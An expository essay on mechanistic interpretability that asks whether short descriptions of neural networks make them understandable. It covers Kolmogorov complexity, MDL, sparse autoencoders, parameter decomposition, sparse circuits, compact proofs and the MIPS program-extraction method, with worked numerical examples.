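# Does a Short Program Describing a Neural Network Make the Network Understandable?

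## What a short description of a network is, and what it means to understand one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a long list of numbers, its weights. The network takes an input, such as the brightness values of a photograph, multiplies those values by weights, adds up the products, and passes the sums through a simple fixed function. It repeats this layer by layer until it produces an output, such as the label "cat". The numbers it computes along the way are called activations, and they change from one photograph to the next while the weights stay the same. Engineers write a training program that sets the weights, starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a collection of examples. Because networks are, as *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) puts it, grown and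 not built, researchers typically do not know how a network performs its task.

Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. In its most ambitious form, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), it aims to specify a network's computation completely, perhaps as explicitly as pseudocode, the informal program text that textbooks use to describe algorithms. A page of pseudocode would be much shorter than the millions of numbers it replaced. Whether someone who read that page would understand the network is a separate question, and answering it requires a measure of length and an account of understanding.

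### Measuring length

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to write it down in a stated language or code. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, uses sequences of 10,000 binary digits to illustrate that any regularity in data allows some compression. One sequence is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program with a loop can print. Another comes from tossing a fair coin. With extremely high probability, the shortest program that prints the coin tosses contains the whole sequence, so it is no shorter than the sequence itself. A third sequence has about four times as many zeros as ones and no other pattern, and it compresses to a fixed fraction of its length.

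Kolmogorov complexity takes this to the limit. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs a given object, which Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, write as

K(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where x is the object as a string of bits, U is a fixed general-purpose computer, p is a program for it and |p| is the program's length in bits. The value depends somewhat on the choice of language. More awkwardly, no program exists that returns the shortest program for every x. A researcher who finds a 300-line program for a network therefore knows that 300 lines suffice, and has no general method for showing that 200 would not.

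Kolmogorov complexity demands exact reproduction. The principle of minimum description length (MDL) allows a description to be wrong in places and charges for the mistakes. Among candidate hypotheses H for data D, it selects the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H)

The first term is the length of the hypothesis. The second is the length of the data's description for a reader who already has the hypothesis. That description is in effect a list of what the hypothesis fails to account for.

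Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes, and D is the list of its answers on 10,000 images that the reader already has. Listing the answers individually takes about 33,200 bits. A program of 2,000 bits reproduces all but 50 of them. Each correction takes about 13.3 bits to identify the image and 3.2 bits to give the network's answer, so the 50 corrections add about 820 bits, for a total of about 2,820. A second program, of 5,000 bits, reproduces every answer. MDL selects the first program because its total is smaller. Someone who wants to know exactly when the network mislabels an image might well choose the second, and neither total accounts for the effort of reading the program.

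### What the description describes

A behavioural description gives the outputs that a network produces for its inputs, while a mechanistic description gives the internal steps that produce them. Two textbook versions of Euclid's algorithm, which Seiller (2026) discusses for another purpose in *Mathematical Informatics*, illustrate the difference. Both find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, x and y. The first subtracts y from x until x is smaller than y, swaps the two, and repeats until y reaches zero. The second replaces the repeated subtraction with a single operation that takes the remainder of x divided by y. For positive whole numbers both versions always give the same answer, so no behavioural description can distinguish them. Their mechanistic descriptions differ, since a program that finds the remainder by long division fits the second version but not the first.

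Faithfulness is the degree to which a description matches the network, and we therefore have to specify whether we mean the network's behaviour or its internal computation. If a network outputs greatest common divisors, either version of Euclid's algorithm describes its behaviour faithfully, but both may be wrong about what happens between its layers. Researchers use terms more loosely than these definitions imply. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, count four uses of the word "mechanistic" in interpretability research, from a narrow one that requires a causal claim to a broad one that covers any exploration of a model's internals.

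Lee Sharkey's research agenda *Sparsify* (2024) draws a second distinction, between mathematical and semantic descriptions. A mathematical description divides the network into unlabelled parts, which might be single neurons or patterns of activation, and a semantic description labels those parts. Sharkey gives the example of a part labelled a "noun gender feature". The label is justified if it leads to correct predictions, for instance that a network without this part will no longer put the right article before a noun.

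Sharkey uses the distinction to explain why hearing someone read out a network's weights would be so unsatisfying. The network is the most accurate mathematical description of itself, but that description is very long and contains no semantic description. A shorter list of parts would still lack the semantic description. In the discussion below the agenda, Sharkey withdrew the word "explanation" for the mathematical description, arguing that explanation implies understanding and that understanding requires both kinds of description.

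Readers of the agenda also disputed how short such a description could be. One argued that a full account of a 10-terabyte model should take around 10 terabytes, or ten million copies of *Moby Dick*, and perhaps only 100,000 copies if it could use concepts people already have. Another thought that the shortest program with the same performance probably looks nothing like a neural network. Both claims are guesses, but they are compatible, because the first is about describing the network's own parts and the second is about matching its behaviour, which a very different program may do in far less space.

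### Understanding as a set of abilities

Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, treat understanding as the ability to predict a network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals such as controlling it. This is a useful start because people can test abilities. A person who understands a program may have at least four distinct abilities: to work out its output for a new input (simulatability), to foresee where it will fail, to deliberately change what it does, and to explain why it works.

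The subtraction version of Euclid's algorithm is only a few lines long, yet a person can have some of the four abilities without the others. Anyone who can subtract can simulate it. Starting from 12 and 8, the program subtracts once to get 4, swaps to 8 and 4, subtracts twice to reach 0, swaps again and returns 4. A pupil can do this many times without noticing that the program fails on 6 and −4, where subtracting a negative number makes x larger and the loop never ends. Someone who notices can repair the program by removing minus signs from the input, without knowing why repeated subtraction yields a greatest common divisor. The reason is that any number that divides both x and y also divides x − y, and any number that divides both y and x − y also divides x, so each subtraction leaves the common divisors unchanged. A mathematician who understands this may still be unable to run the program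 by hand on two 200-digit numbers.

So a claim that a reader "understands" a short program needs to specify which ability the reader has. The gap between these abilities is much wider for trained networks.

### The short program that everyone understands

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, observe that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Practitioners understand these lines and teach them to students. After training, practitioners also have every weight and can inspect every activation, which in one sense is a complete description of the network. But Lillicrap and Kording write that practitioners still cannot say how the network classifies an image as a cat or a dog, beyond pointing to the weights and the elementary operations.

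Lillicrap and Kording hold that compactness has so far been necessary for anything they would call meaningful understanding, but not sufficient. Researchers had compressed networks that classify photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset, to about 100,000 parameters, and people still could not understand them in any meaningful sense. Lillicrap and Kording attribute part of the difficulty to the world rather than the network. Three rules are enough to play unbeatable tic-tac-toe, which has 255,168 possible games, but nobody knows a comparably compact way to evaluate a position in Go. What an adult knows about balloons (that they are rubber or foil, that children and clowns hold them) does not follow from any general law, so a system that has this knowledge must store it somewhere.

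The paper is an essay that does not measure readers' understanding. Its evidence is what its authors and their colleagues feel they grasp. It also dates from 2019, and it leaves open the possibility that someone will find an intermediate language in which trained networks can be described. The contrast it draws does not depend on any of this, because it can be restated in terms of the four abilities. A person who knows the training code can deliberately change the data or architecture and get a working variant. That person can also give a general reason why the network works, namely that training reduced its errors. But they cannot work out the label for a new photograph or say which photographs the network will get wrong.

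The understood code is, moreover, a description of the trained network that nobody understands. Training is a computation. Given the code, the data and the random seed (the number that fixes every random choice in the run), anyone can repeat the run and arrive at the same weights, provided that the arithmetic is reproducible to the last digit. Researchers who measure description length exploit this. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) imagines two parties, Alice and Bob, who share the architecture, the starting weights, the training method and the unlabelled inputs. Once Alice has sent the labels, Bob can reconstruct the trained parameters, though Alice never sent a weight. In the notation above, with w for the weights and c for a constant,

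K(w | data) ≤ |training code| + |seed| + c

The left-hand side is the length of the shortest program that outputs the weights from the data. *Measuring Information Transfer in Neural Networks* (2020) goes further and sets this length to zero when the initial weights and the training procedure are already known.

The condition on the data matters because a set of training images can take up more storage than the weights, and then the whole package is compact only for someone who already has the images. Finzi and colleagues discuss AlphaZero, a game-playing system that avoids this complication because it trained on no human games. Its weights come from the rules of the game and a learning algorithm, both simple to describe, so its large, superhuman network contains very little information by Kolmogorov's measure. They regard this as a defect of the measure, which assumes an observer with unlimited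 computing power.

The training code describes how the weights came about, not how they work, but description length can't distinguish the two. A program that trains the network and then runs it on a photograph is short, given the data. It matches the network's outputs exactly, and its final stage performs the same multiplications. But a person who wants to simulate the program has to carry out the entire training run first.

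### The strongest claim for a link

Many researchers nevertheless expect shortness and understanding to go together. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) states that compression and comprehension are closely linked, and that good explanations compress observations by exploiting regularities. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) also prefer the shorter of two explanations, other things being equal. But they also require that a reader be able to understand each part separately, because the parts can combine in far too many ways to hold in working memory.

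Seiller's claim is bolder. He defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose arrows carry the names of operations, and a program implements the algorithm if it results from putting a smaller program in the place of each name. A program P has a succinct algorithm A if

size(A) ≤ f(size(P))

for some chosen function f that grows more slowly than its argument, so that the algorithm becomes a vanishing fraction of the program as programs get larger. A network's full list of matrices would formally count as an algorithm, but Seiller does not regard it as an informative one. If a network has a succinct algorithm, he argues, this may count as "a strong intensional form of explainability", where "intensional" means that it concerns how the network computes and not merely which outputs it gives. This excludes the training code, which generates the weights without being an outline of the steps that the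 trained network takes.

He also argues that such algorithms are rare. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits and fewer than 2ᵐ⁺¹ descriptions of at most m bits, so if m grows more slowly than n, the share of programs with a short description tends to zero. This result applies to programs picked at random, but training does not pick weights that way, so trained networks may be among the exceptions.

Seiller's link between succinct algorithms and Kolmogorov complexity assumes that a fixed procedure turns the algorithm back into the program. Without that assumption, the definition of a succinct algorithm fails, because his definition of implementation lets a name stand for any program, however large. A graph with a single arrow labelled "classify the image" would then be a succinct algorithm for every image classifier, even though the label would stand for the entire program.

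Even with the assumption in place, the claim is only about the algorithm's size, not whether people can understand it. Seiller leaves f open. For a network of 10¹² bits, f(n) = n / log₂ n would allow an "algorithm" of up to about three gigabytes, while the square root of n would allow one of up to 125 kilobytes, which a person could at least read through. He writes that algorithms are meant to be intelligible and communicable, but his definition constrains only their size, and he reports no test on readers. It remains unproved that someone who has the succinct algorithm can simulate the network on a new input, predict its errors, change it or explain why it works.

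## Which description is made short: activations, weights, circuits or proofs

Seiller's definition concerns a short outline of a whole program. Interpretability researchers who minimise length usually shorten something else: the record of a network's activations on one input, the list of weights that matter for that input, the part of the network that performs one task, or a proof that the network performs well. A network may have a short description of one of these and only long descriptions of the others, and a reader learns something different from each.

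### Short codes for activations

A language model processes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of numbers called activations. In the smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this list has 768 numbers, and a single number seldom matches a concept that a person would recognise. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network with two parts. Its encoder converts the 768 numbers into a much longer list of mostly zeros, and its decoder converts the longer list back into an approximation of the original. Each position in the longer list belongs to a feature, which is a fixed pattern of activations. The decoder multiplies each feature by the number in its position and adds up the results. Researchers work out what a feature means by looking at the texts for which its number is not zero.

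Ayonrinde and colleagues treat this as a problem of sending messages. Someone who wants to transmit the activations for a large body of text can send the decoder once, and then only the nonzero numbers for each token. If the dictionary (the full set of features) has D entries, L₀ of them are active and each active value takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

Describing a set of 768 GPT-2 activations with a published autoencoder takes about 1,405 bits, given 65 active features out of 25,000 and 7 bits per value. Sending the activations directly, at 7 bits each, takes 5,376 bits. Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison slightly favours the autoencoder, because it recovers only 93% of the variance in the activations.

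The logarithm is there because the receiver has to know which features are active. Researchers commonly train autoencoders for sparsity, meaning few active features, and ignore this cost. If K of N features are active, identifying them takes

log₂ (N choose K)

bits. For 32 active features, this is about 330 bits with a dictionary of 2¹⁴ (16,384) features and about 522 bits with one of 2²⁰ (about a million). The two codes are equally sparse, but the second takes over half as many bits again to say which features are active. At the extreme, an autoencoder could have a separate feature for every list of activations in its data. Only one feature would ever be active at a time, and the dictionary would be a copy of the data.

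Ayonrinde and colleagues used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, to test whether minimising description length avoids this. They trained autoencoders with different dictionary sizes and levels of sparsity, kept those with the same reconstruction error, and calculated the description length of each. Autoencoders with small dictionaries and many active features had features that looked like dots or small fragments of digits, while those with large dictionaries and very few active features had features that looked like entire digits from the dataset. The autoencoder with the shortest description was between these extremes, and its features were pen strokes that several digits could share. This is the paper's main evidence that minimal length gives more intuitive features, but it comes from the researchers' own inspection of a sample of features, and the images are far simpler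 than a language model's activations.

Minimising description length and maximising sparsity can also favour different features when features overlap. Suppose features A and B are each active on 10% of tokens, independently of each other. The autoencoder can represent the overlap by activating both, or it can have a third feature for "A and B" and use the original two only where one of them occurs alone. The third feature always lowers the average number of active features, in this case from 0.20 to 0.19 per token. But if the sender encodes each feature separately, it increases the description length from about 0.94 to 0.95 bits per token. If A and B instead occur together on 9% of tokens, the third feature reduces the description length to about 0.60 bits. So minimising length adds a feature for a combination only if the combination is common enough.

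None of this makes a code readable if the meaning of a feature depends on which others are active. Independent additivity is Ayonrinde and colleagues' formal version of their requirement that a reader be able to understand each part separately. Writing z for the full list, zᵢ for the part that belongs to feature i and e for the explanation, they require

e(z) ≈ Σ e(zᵢ)

A reader can then interpret each feature once and combine the interpretations, as with the words in "big blue bouncy ball". Without this condition, a reader of the GPT-2 autoencoder might have to learn what each of 312 million pairs of features means. A decoder that adds up its features meets the condition for the activations, but verbal explanations may not add up in the same way. In "fake diamond", for example, the first word changes how the second should be read, since a fake diamond is not a diamond.

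Someone who knows the dictionary can read off what the network represents at a given token. But learning 25,000 entries is a large task, and the formula for description length per token leaves it out because the sender transmits the dictionary only once. The code also describes the state of one layer without the steps that lead to the next, so it can't be used to simulate the network.

### Short lists of weights

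A network's weights, together with the simple fixed functions between layers, carry out its computation. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) look for a short description of the weights that a network uses on each input. They call their method adversarial parameter decomposition.

The method starts by writing each weight matrix W approximately as a sum of very simple matrices, or subcomponents:

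W ≈ Σ u꜀ v꜀ᵀ

Each subcomponent measures how strongly the incoming activations match one pattern, v꜀, and adds a corresponding amount of another pattern, u꜀, to the output. A second network assigns each subcomponent a causal importance between 0 and 1 for every token, where 0 means that removing the subcomponent should leave the model's output unchanged. Training lowers these importances so that each token needs as few subcomponents as possible. It also penalizes subcomponents that are active often, which encourages splitting those that do several unrelated jobs.

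Low importances are only informative if the unimportant subcomponents don't matter. To check this, training switches them off partly or wholly, in many combinations, and penalises any change in the output. It picks some combinations at random and finds others by searching for those that change the output most, which is the "adversarial" part.

Bushnaq and colleagues use a lookup table to explain why the test must be so strict. The table has one component for every input x, which produces the network's output on x and has importance 1 on x and 0 on all other inputs. One more component, with importance 0 everywhere, is added so that the components sum to the network's actual weights. Each input then has a one-component description that reproduces the output perfectly. But these components can be constructed without looking inside the network, and they give no information about new inputs.

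This decomposition passes a test that switches off all the unimportant components together, but fails if some are left on, because components made for other inputs then interfere with the output. If a decomposition passes whichever unimportant components are switched off, its descriptions can also be merged. When one set of components accounts for the output on one input and another accounts for it on a second input, the two sets together will give approximately the right output on both. A reader could in principle build up an account of the whole network this way.

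The team applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, of which about 10,000 were in use after training, with an average of 205 needed per token. When they varied the number allowed from half to four times the original, the number in use hardly changed. This is good evidence against a lookup table, which would have used the extra subcomponents.

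The robustness results are weaker. The team measured how far the outputs changed using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of output probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. The divergence from the original model was 0.83 after about 20 steps of the adversarial search and 40.2 after 320 steps, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents change the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think a decomposition should withstand every attack, because an adversarial search can exploit tiny amounts of noise in parts of the network that are irrelevant in practice. They have no settled view of how much robustness is enough.

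The short description also loses accuracy without an adversary. When the team scaled each subcomponent by its importance, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 9.4% of its training compute. The description leaves out a good deal of what the model learned during the rest of training.

The reader gains a set of parts with fairly specific roles. For example, one subcomponent in an attention layer (a layer that moves information between tokens) responds to the word "it", and another responds to forms of "to be". The team also changed the model's predictions of emoticons by editing a single subcomponent by hand, a modest example of changing a network deliberately. They compared the subcomponents' interpretability with that of other methods using a language model as the judge, so the scores don't show how well people understand the subcomponents.

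Even a perfect list of 205 subcomponents would leave out how they interact in the nonlinear steps between them. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they ultimately want short descriptions of the computation, and that minimising the description of the weights is "merely a proxy measure" for this. They also write that they have no principled way to measure how simple a subcomponent's computation is.

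### Small circuits

A circuit is a part of a network responsible for a particular behaviour. In ordinary networks, circuits tend to be large and tangled. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) avoid this problem by training transformers, the standard architecture for language models, in which nearly all the weights are zero. The networks learned to predict Python code, and in the sparsest, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

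The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network has to choose between two continuations. For each task, they removed as many nodes (very small units, such as single neurons) as possible while keeping the error below a fixed level. They froze each removed node at its average value so that it could no longer respond to the input. Each nonzero weight between two remaining nodes is an edge, and the paper measures interpretability mainly by the average number of edges in the resulting circuits. By this measure, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicts code equally well.

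One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes two numbers at the opening mark. The first is positive for either kind of mark, and the second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention layer uses the first number to locate the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where its sign determines the closing mark. A person who has read this description can simulate the circuit by hand.

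In another task, the network must decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detector's value over all preceding tokens, and predicts two closing brackets if the average is high enough. The researchers used this account to predict two errors. Unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the network close a simple list twice. A very long nested list should dilute the average and make the network close the list only once. Both predictions were correct, and the second error also occurred in ordinary networks of similar capability.

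Of the evidence so far, this is the clearest case of a short description letting readers predict a network's failures. But the readers were the researchers themselves. They spent about a day on each circuit, and they chose three simple-looking ones to interpret by hand.

The number of edges is also a poor guide to how hard these circuits were to understand, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that "circuit size is only a proxy for interpretability". After some redundant parts are merged by hand, the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, fewer than the quotation circuit. Yet they describe its task as more complex and are less confident of their interpretation. The bracket circuit's main components also have 283 edges to the rest of the network, compared with 41 for the quotation circuit, so it would be harder to find without knowing the task in advance.

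A network can have smaller circuits and still take longer to describe. When the researchers enlarged the network but kept the number of nonzero weights fixed, its circuits shrank and its predictions improved. However, stating which weights were nonzero took more bits, just as it takes more bits to identify 32 features in a larger dictionary. Someone interested in one task would still prefer the larger network.

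*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse transformers can be interpreted individually, far more than in ordinary networks. The restriction to nonzero weights matters because nearly every weight has a trivial explanation in a network where 999 out of 1,000 weights are zero.

These results describe networks trained to be sparse, not the networks people use. Gao and colleagues began to connect the two by training a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse network's activation for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the ordinary network, the ordinary network became more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. However, sparse networks need 100 to 1,000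 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same capability. Gao and colleagues also consider it possible that more capable models perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

### Short proofs

A small circuit may omit something important, and its size doesn't show whether it does. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) consider size and faithfulness together by asking how much an explanation helps to prove about a model's performance. They trained 151 small transformers, from different random starting weights, to output the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right 99.92% of the time on average.

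A proof in this setting guarantees that a network's accuracy is at least some value b. It combines an argument that holds for any weights with a calculation on the particular network's weights, which produces b. Gross and colleagues measure the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The most direct proof runs the network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs and counts the correct answers, which gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network.

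Shorter proofs depend on knowing how the network works. Its attention layer gives each of the four numbers a weight, which grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1 in the number. The network then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so the largest dominates. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The team used this knowledge in two stages. They first showed that if a network is correct on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it must also be correct on the more varied inputs made from them. The number of cases then grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. To go below the cube, they grouped together all numbers that are sufficiently far below the maximum, and assumed the worst about each group. They tried 102 proof strategies altogether, of which three illustrate the trade-off:

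| Proof | Operations (estimate) | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 2⁴⁷ | 0.9992 | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 0.9531 | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 0.702 | 2¹³ |

The last column is the team's measure of missing understanding. It counts how many numbers are still needed to describe the network's behaviour once someone accepts the proof's assumptions about its structure.

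"Weight the largest number most heavily and copy it" is a short explanation of these networks that seems complete, but a proof that makes full use of it guarantees an accuracy of only about 70%. The guarantee falls short because the explanation leaves out small irregularities, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the most harmful way, even if they mostly cancel out. In one attempt, Gross and colleagues simplified three matrices separately, and the worst-case error of their product was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect there is often no short, readable reason why such errors stay small, which would be a serious obstacle in larger networks.

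Faithfulness also had its own effect. Among proofs of the same length that simplified the attention layer to a single pattern, the guarantees tended to be better for networks whose attention layer was close to that pattern. *Evaluating Explanations* therefore presents compact proofs as a way to grade any mechanistic explanation on accuracy and simplicity together, and cites further work from 2024 and 2025 on the method.

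In a reply on *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, a series of online posts, Jason Gross drew a more general conclusion about what researchers should compress. Bushnaq had called it premature to worry about the trade-off between an explanation's completeness and its length. He wrote that he does not understand how GPT-4 can talk, just as a 17th-century scholar would not understand how a Toyota Corolla can move. A description of every plate and cable would not help the scholar much.

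Gross answered that compression should be measured from the complete record of running a network on all its training data, not from a list of its weights. He treats this record as the uncompressed explanation of the network's behaviour, and argues that understanding comes from compressing it, not just the source code. Each network in his experiment has 8,320 weights, which someone could store in fewer bits without making it any easier to establish that the network works. The three proofs in the table concern the same weights, but the calculation they require shrinks by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million, across them. The argument also explains why training code is an unsatisfying description of a trained network, since the short code takes an enormous amount of computation to run.

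It is less clear that a person can understand a short proof. The sub-cubic proof still requires about two million operations, which nobody would follow by hand. People read the general argument instead, and Gross and colleagues leave its length out of their measure because it is small compared with the weights. They found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer unexplained dimensions, but they did not test readers, and they report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights. Gross's version of the car example has a similar gap. He suggests that a scholar who knew about sparks and burning fuel could follow a frame-by-frame account of the engine and accept that the car can move. The scholar would then only have to fit the explanation into his head all at once, but that is most of what understanding the car requires.

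### Counting the cost of interpretation

Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, include the reader in the calculation. They divide the length of an explanation into two terms:

L(M, I) = Lʳᵉᵖ(M) + Lⁱⁿᵗ(M, I)

where M is the network, divided into parts in a particular way, and I is the interpretation of the parts. The representation complexity Lʳᵉᵖ is the number of bits needed to write down the parts and the connections between them. The interpretation complexity Lⁱⁿᵗ is the cost of relating the parts to concepts that the reader has. The first term depends only on the network and how one divides it, while the second varies from reader to reader.

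They calculate the first term for a small classifier that takes 64 numbers as input and identifies an animal and its colour. They count 8 bits for each weight and 16 bits for each part or connection. The classifier takes 2,096 bits as a single block and 1,824 bits when divided into three parts, with a shared part that feeds both the animal output and the colour output. The colour output does not need the shared part, and removing the connection between them reduces the total to 1,744 bits. Removing it also makes the classifier easier to understand, because a reader can study colour without considering the animal.

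Shortening and understanding go together here, but Gauderis and colleagues point out that they can also conflict. A more compact division of a network might replace parts that match familiar concepts with parts that match nothing the reader knows. They therefore propose a parsimony criterion, under which a shorter representation improves the explanation only if

decrease in Lʳᵉᵖ ≥ increase in Lⁱⁿᵗ

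Applying the criterion requires a value for Lⁱⁿᵗ. In the classifier example, Gauderis and colleagues simply judge that it does not rise. They also prove that compression always satisfies the criterion if the code gives shorter descriptions to networks that are easier to interpret. This is true almost by construction, since anyone who designs such a code must already know which networks are easier to interpret. They suggest instead using codes that favour sparsity or hierarchy, hoping that readers find these properties helpful. Their case for these codes depends on a conjecture that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a capable network, though they point out that their proofs do not.

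## Extracting a Python program from a trained network

A short description should be easier to interpret when it is in a language that readers already know, as Python is for many people. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a method called MIPS, for mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis, which trains a network on examples of inputs and outputs and then automatically converts the trained network into a Python program.

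### From weights to formulas

MIPS trains recurrent networks, which read a list one item at a time and keep what they need for later in a few numbers called the hidden state. Such a network consists of two functions:

hᵢ = f(hᵢ₋₁, xᵢ)

yᵢ = g(hᵢ)

Here xᵢ is the current item, hᵢ is the hidden state after the network reads it, and yᵢ is the output at that step. Writing f and g as formulas gives the program, which is a loop that updates a few variables with f and computes an output with g.

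Formulas are easier to find in a small network, so MIPS begins by looking for the smallest one that performs the task. Five numbers set the size: the number of values in the hidden state, and the width and depth of f and g. Michaud and colleagues rank the roughly 75 million possible combinations from simple to complex. At each size, MIPS trains five networks from different random starting weights. It moves up the ranking until a network gets everything right in a test batch, then searches back down for the smallest size that works. For the task of returning the item k places back, MIPS found hidden states with k + 1 values, just enough to store the current item and the k before it.

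The weights of even a tiny network usually look random. One reason is that many networks compute the same outputs. If we multiply the hidden state by an invertible matrix A, which mixes its values together, and adjust f and g to undo the mixing, no output changes. When f is linear, with a matrix W that carries the old hidden state into the new one, the mixing replaces W with

W′ = A W A⁻¹

Training begins with random weights and ends at an arbitrary member of this family. MIPS then searches for a simpler member using five operations called normalisers. Whitening rescales the hidden values to keep later calculations stable. The Jordan normal form step chooses A so that the hidden values interact as little as possible, and the Toeplitz step uses the remaining freedom to simplify how the input enters. De-biasing removes constants that have no lasting effect. Quantization rounds every weight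 within 0.01 of an integer to that integer.

The hidden states are still decimals, which MIPS has to replace with bits or integers. On a binary addition task, 10,000 hidden states fell into four tight clusters, which is what two stored bits would produce. The clusters don't show which one stands for 00 and which for 01, so MIPS tries every assignment and keeps the one that gives the shortest Python program. There are 24 assignments for two bits, 40,320 for three and about 21 trillion for four, so this only works for a very small memory.

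On integer tasks, the hidden states tend to lie on a stretched and shifted grid. Michaud and colleagues give a one-dimensional example with the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. Each value is 1.5 times an integer plus 0.2, so MIPS can replace them with 1, 2, 4 and 5. Real hidden states are noisy, and several grids may fit them roughly. MIPS selects the grid with the smallest description length, which counts the bits needed to record the integers plus those needed for the remaining errors, much as the MDL formula does.

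At this point f and g are lookup tables, and MIPS searches for formulas that reproduce them. For bits, it writes a formula that lists every case in which the answer is 1. If the order of the inputs doesn't matter, it also writes a formula that uses only their sum. It then returns the shortest formula. For integers, it first tries a linear formula with whole-number coefficients, and then tries all formulas of up to six symbols. If no formula fits, it inserts a placeholder, so the program runs but gives wrong answers.

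### What MIPS recovered

Michaud and colleagues wrote 62 tasks that each require turning one or two lists of integers into a new list. A task counted as solved if the resulting program was always right on the test data. MIPS solved 32 tasks. GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's leading model at the time of the comparison in January 2024, solved 30 from examples alone and missed 13 of the tasks MIPS solved.

The researchers had already discarded every task that their networks failed to learn, so in each of the 30 failures, the network performs a simple task but MIPS failed to extract a program from it. One of these tasks is to output the largest number so far. A programmer needs only one variable for this, and the network's hidden state was a single number, but MIPS did not find the formula. The 32 successes are also less varied than they might seem, since 19 of the programs only add and subtract.

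Michaud and colleagues found two main reasons for failure. Sometimes noise and nonlinearity distort the grid, so the lookup table contains a few wrong integers, as happened on a task that subtracts the absolute value of the previous number from that of the current one. A person reading the table can still recognise the function, but MIPS requires an exact fit and finds none. MDL would have allowed the simple formula and added the exceptions to the description length. In other cases, such as finding the most frequent number in a list, the network stores information in continuous quantities, so there are no clusters or grid points to find.

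The best-known success is binary addition. The network reads two numbers one pair of bits at a time, starting from the right. MIPS produced a program with two stored bits, a and b, which it updates from the input bits c and d:

new a = b XOR c XOR d

new b = 1 if b + c + d > 1, otherwise 0

XOR gives 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The variable a is the output, and b is the carry, as in column addition. Engineers call this algorithm a ripple-carry adder. MIPS had no access to human-written code, so it recovered the algorithm from what the network had learned.

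A program can be correct and still much longer than necessary. For the task of outputting 1 only when both input bits are 1, MIPS produced a program with two stored bits and an update rule that lists six cases. Four of the cases together mean "both inputs are 1". The other two apply when the inputs differ, and they never affect the output, because the second stored bit is then 0 and later outputs do not depend on either stored bit. A programmer would write "c and d", where c and d are the input bits. The two extra cases presumably record what the network does with its hidden state. If so, a program that reproduces the network's internal steps has to be longer than one that only matches its behaviour.

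### Two programs for the same sum

Michaud and colleagues show the effect of the normalisers with a network that outputs the sum of the last five inputs. They extracted one program without normalisers and one with them. Both programs use five variables and, at each step, compute all the new values from the old ones before calculating the output:

| | Without normalisers | With normalisers |
|---|---|---|
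| Starting values of a, b, c, d, e | 198, −11, −3, 483, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| New a | −b + c + 190 | x |
| New b | b − c − d − e + x + 480 | a |
| New c | b − e + 8 | b |
| New d | −b + e − x + 472 | c |
| New e | a + b − e − 187 | d |
| Output | −d + 483 | a + b + c + d + e |

With the inputs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, the variables take these values:

| Input x | Without normalisers (a, b, c, d, e) | With normalisers (a, b, c, d, e) | Output of both |
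|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198, −10, −3, 482, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 197, −7, −2, 480, 1 | 2, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3 |
| 3 | 195, −3, 0, 477, 2 | 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 6 |
| 4 | 193, 2, 3, 473, 3 | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 10 |
| 5 | 191, 8, 7, 468, 5 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 15 |
| 6 | 189, 14, 11, 463, 7 | 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 | 20 |

The normalised program is a queue. Each new number enters at a, the others move along one place, and the number in e drops out. A reader who sees this can predict, without tracing the program, that the sixth output is 20, not 21, because the 1 has left the queue.

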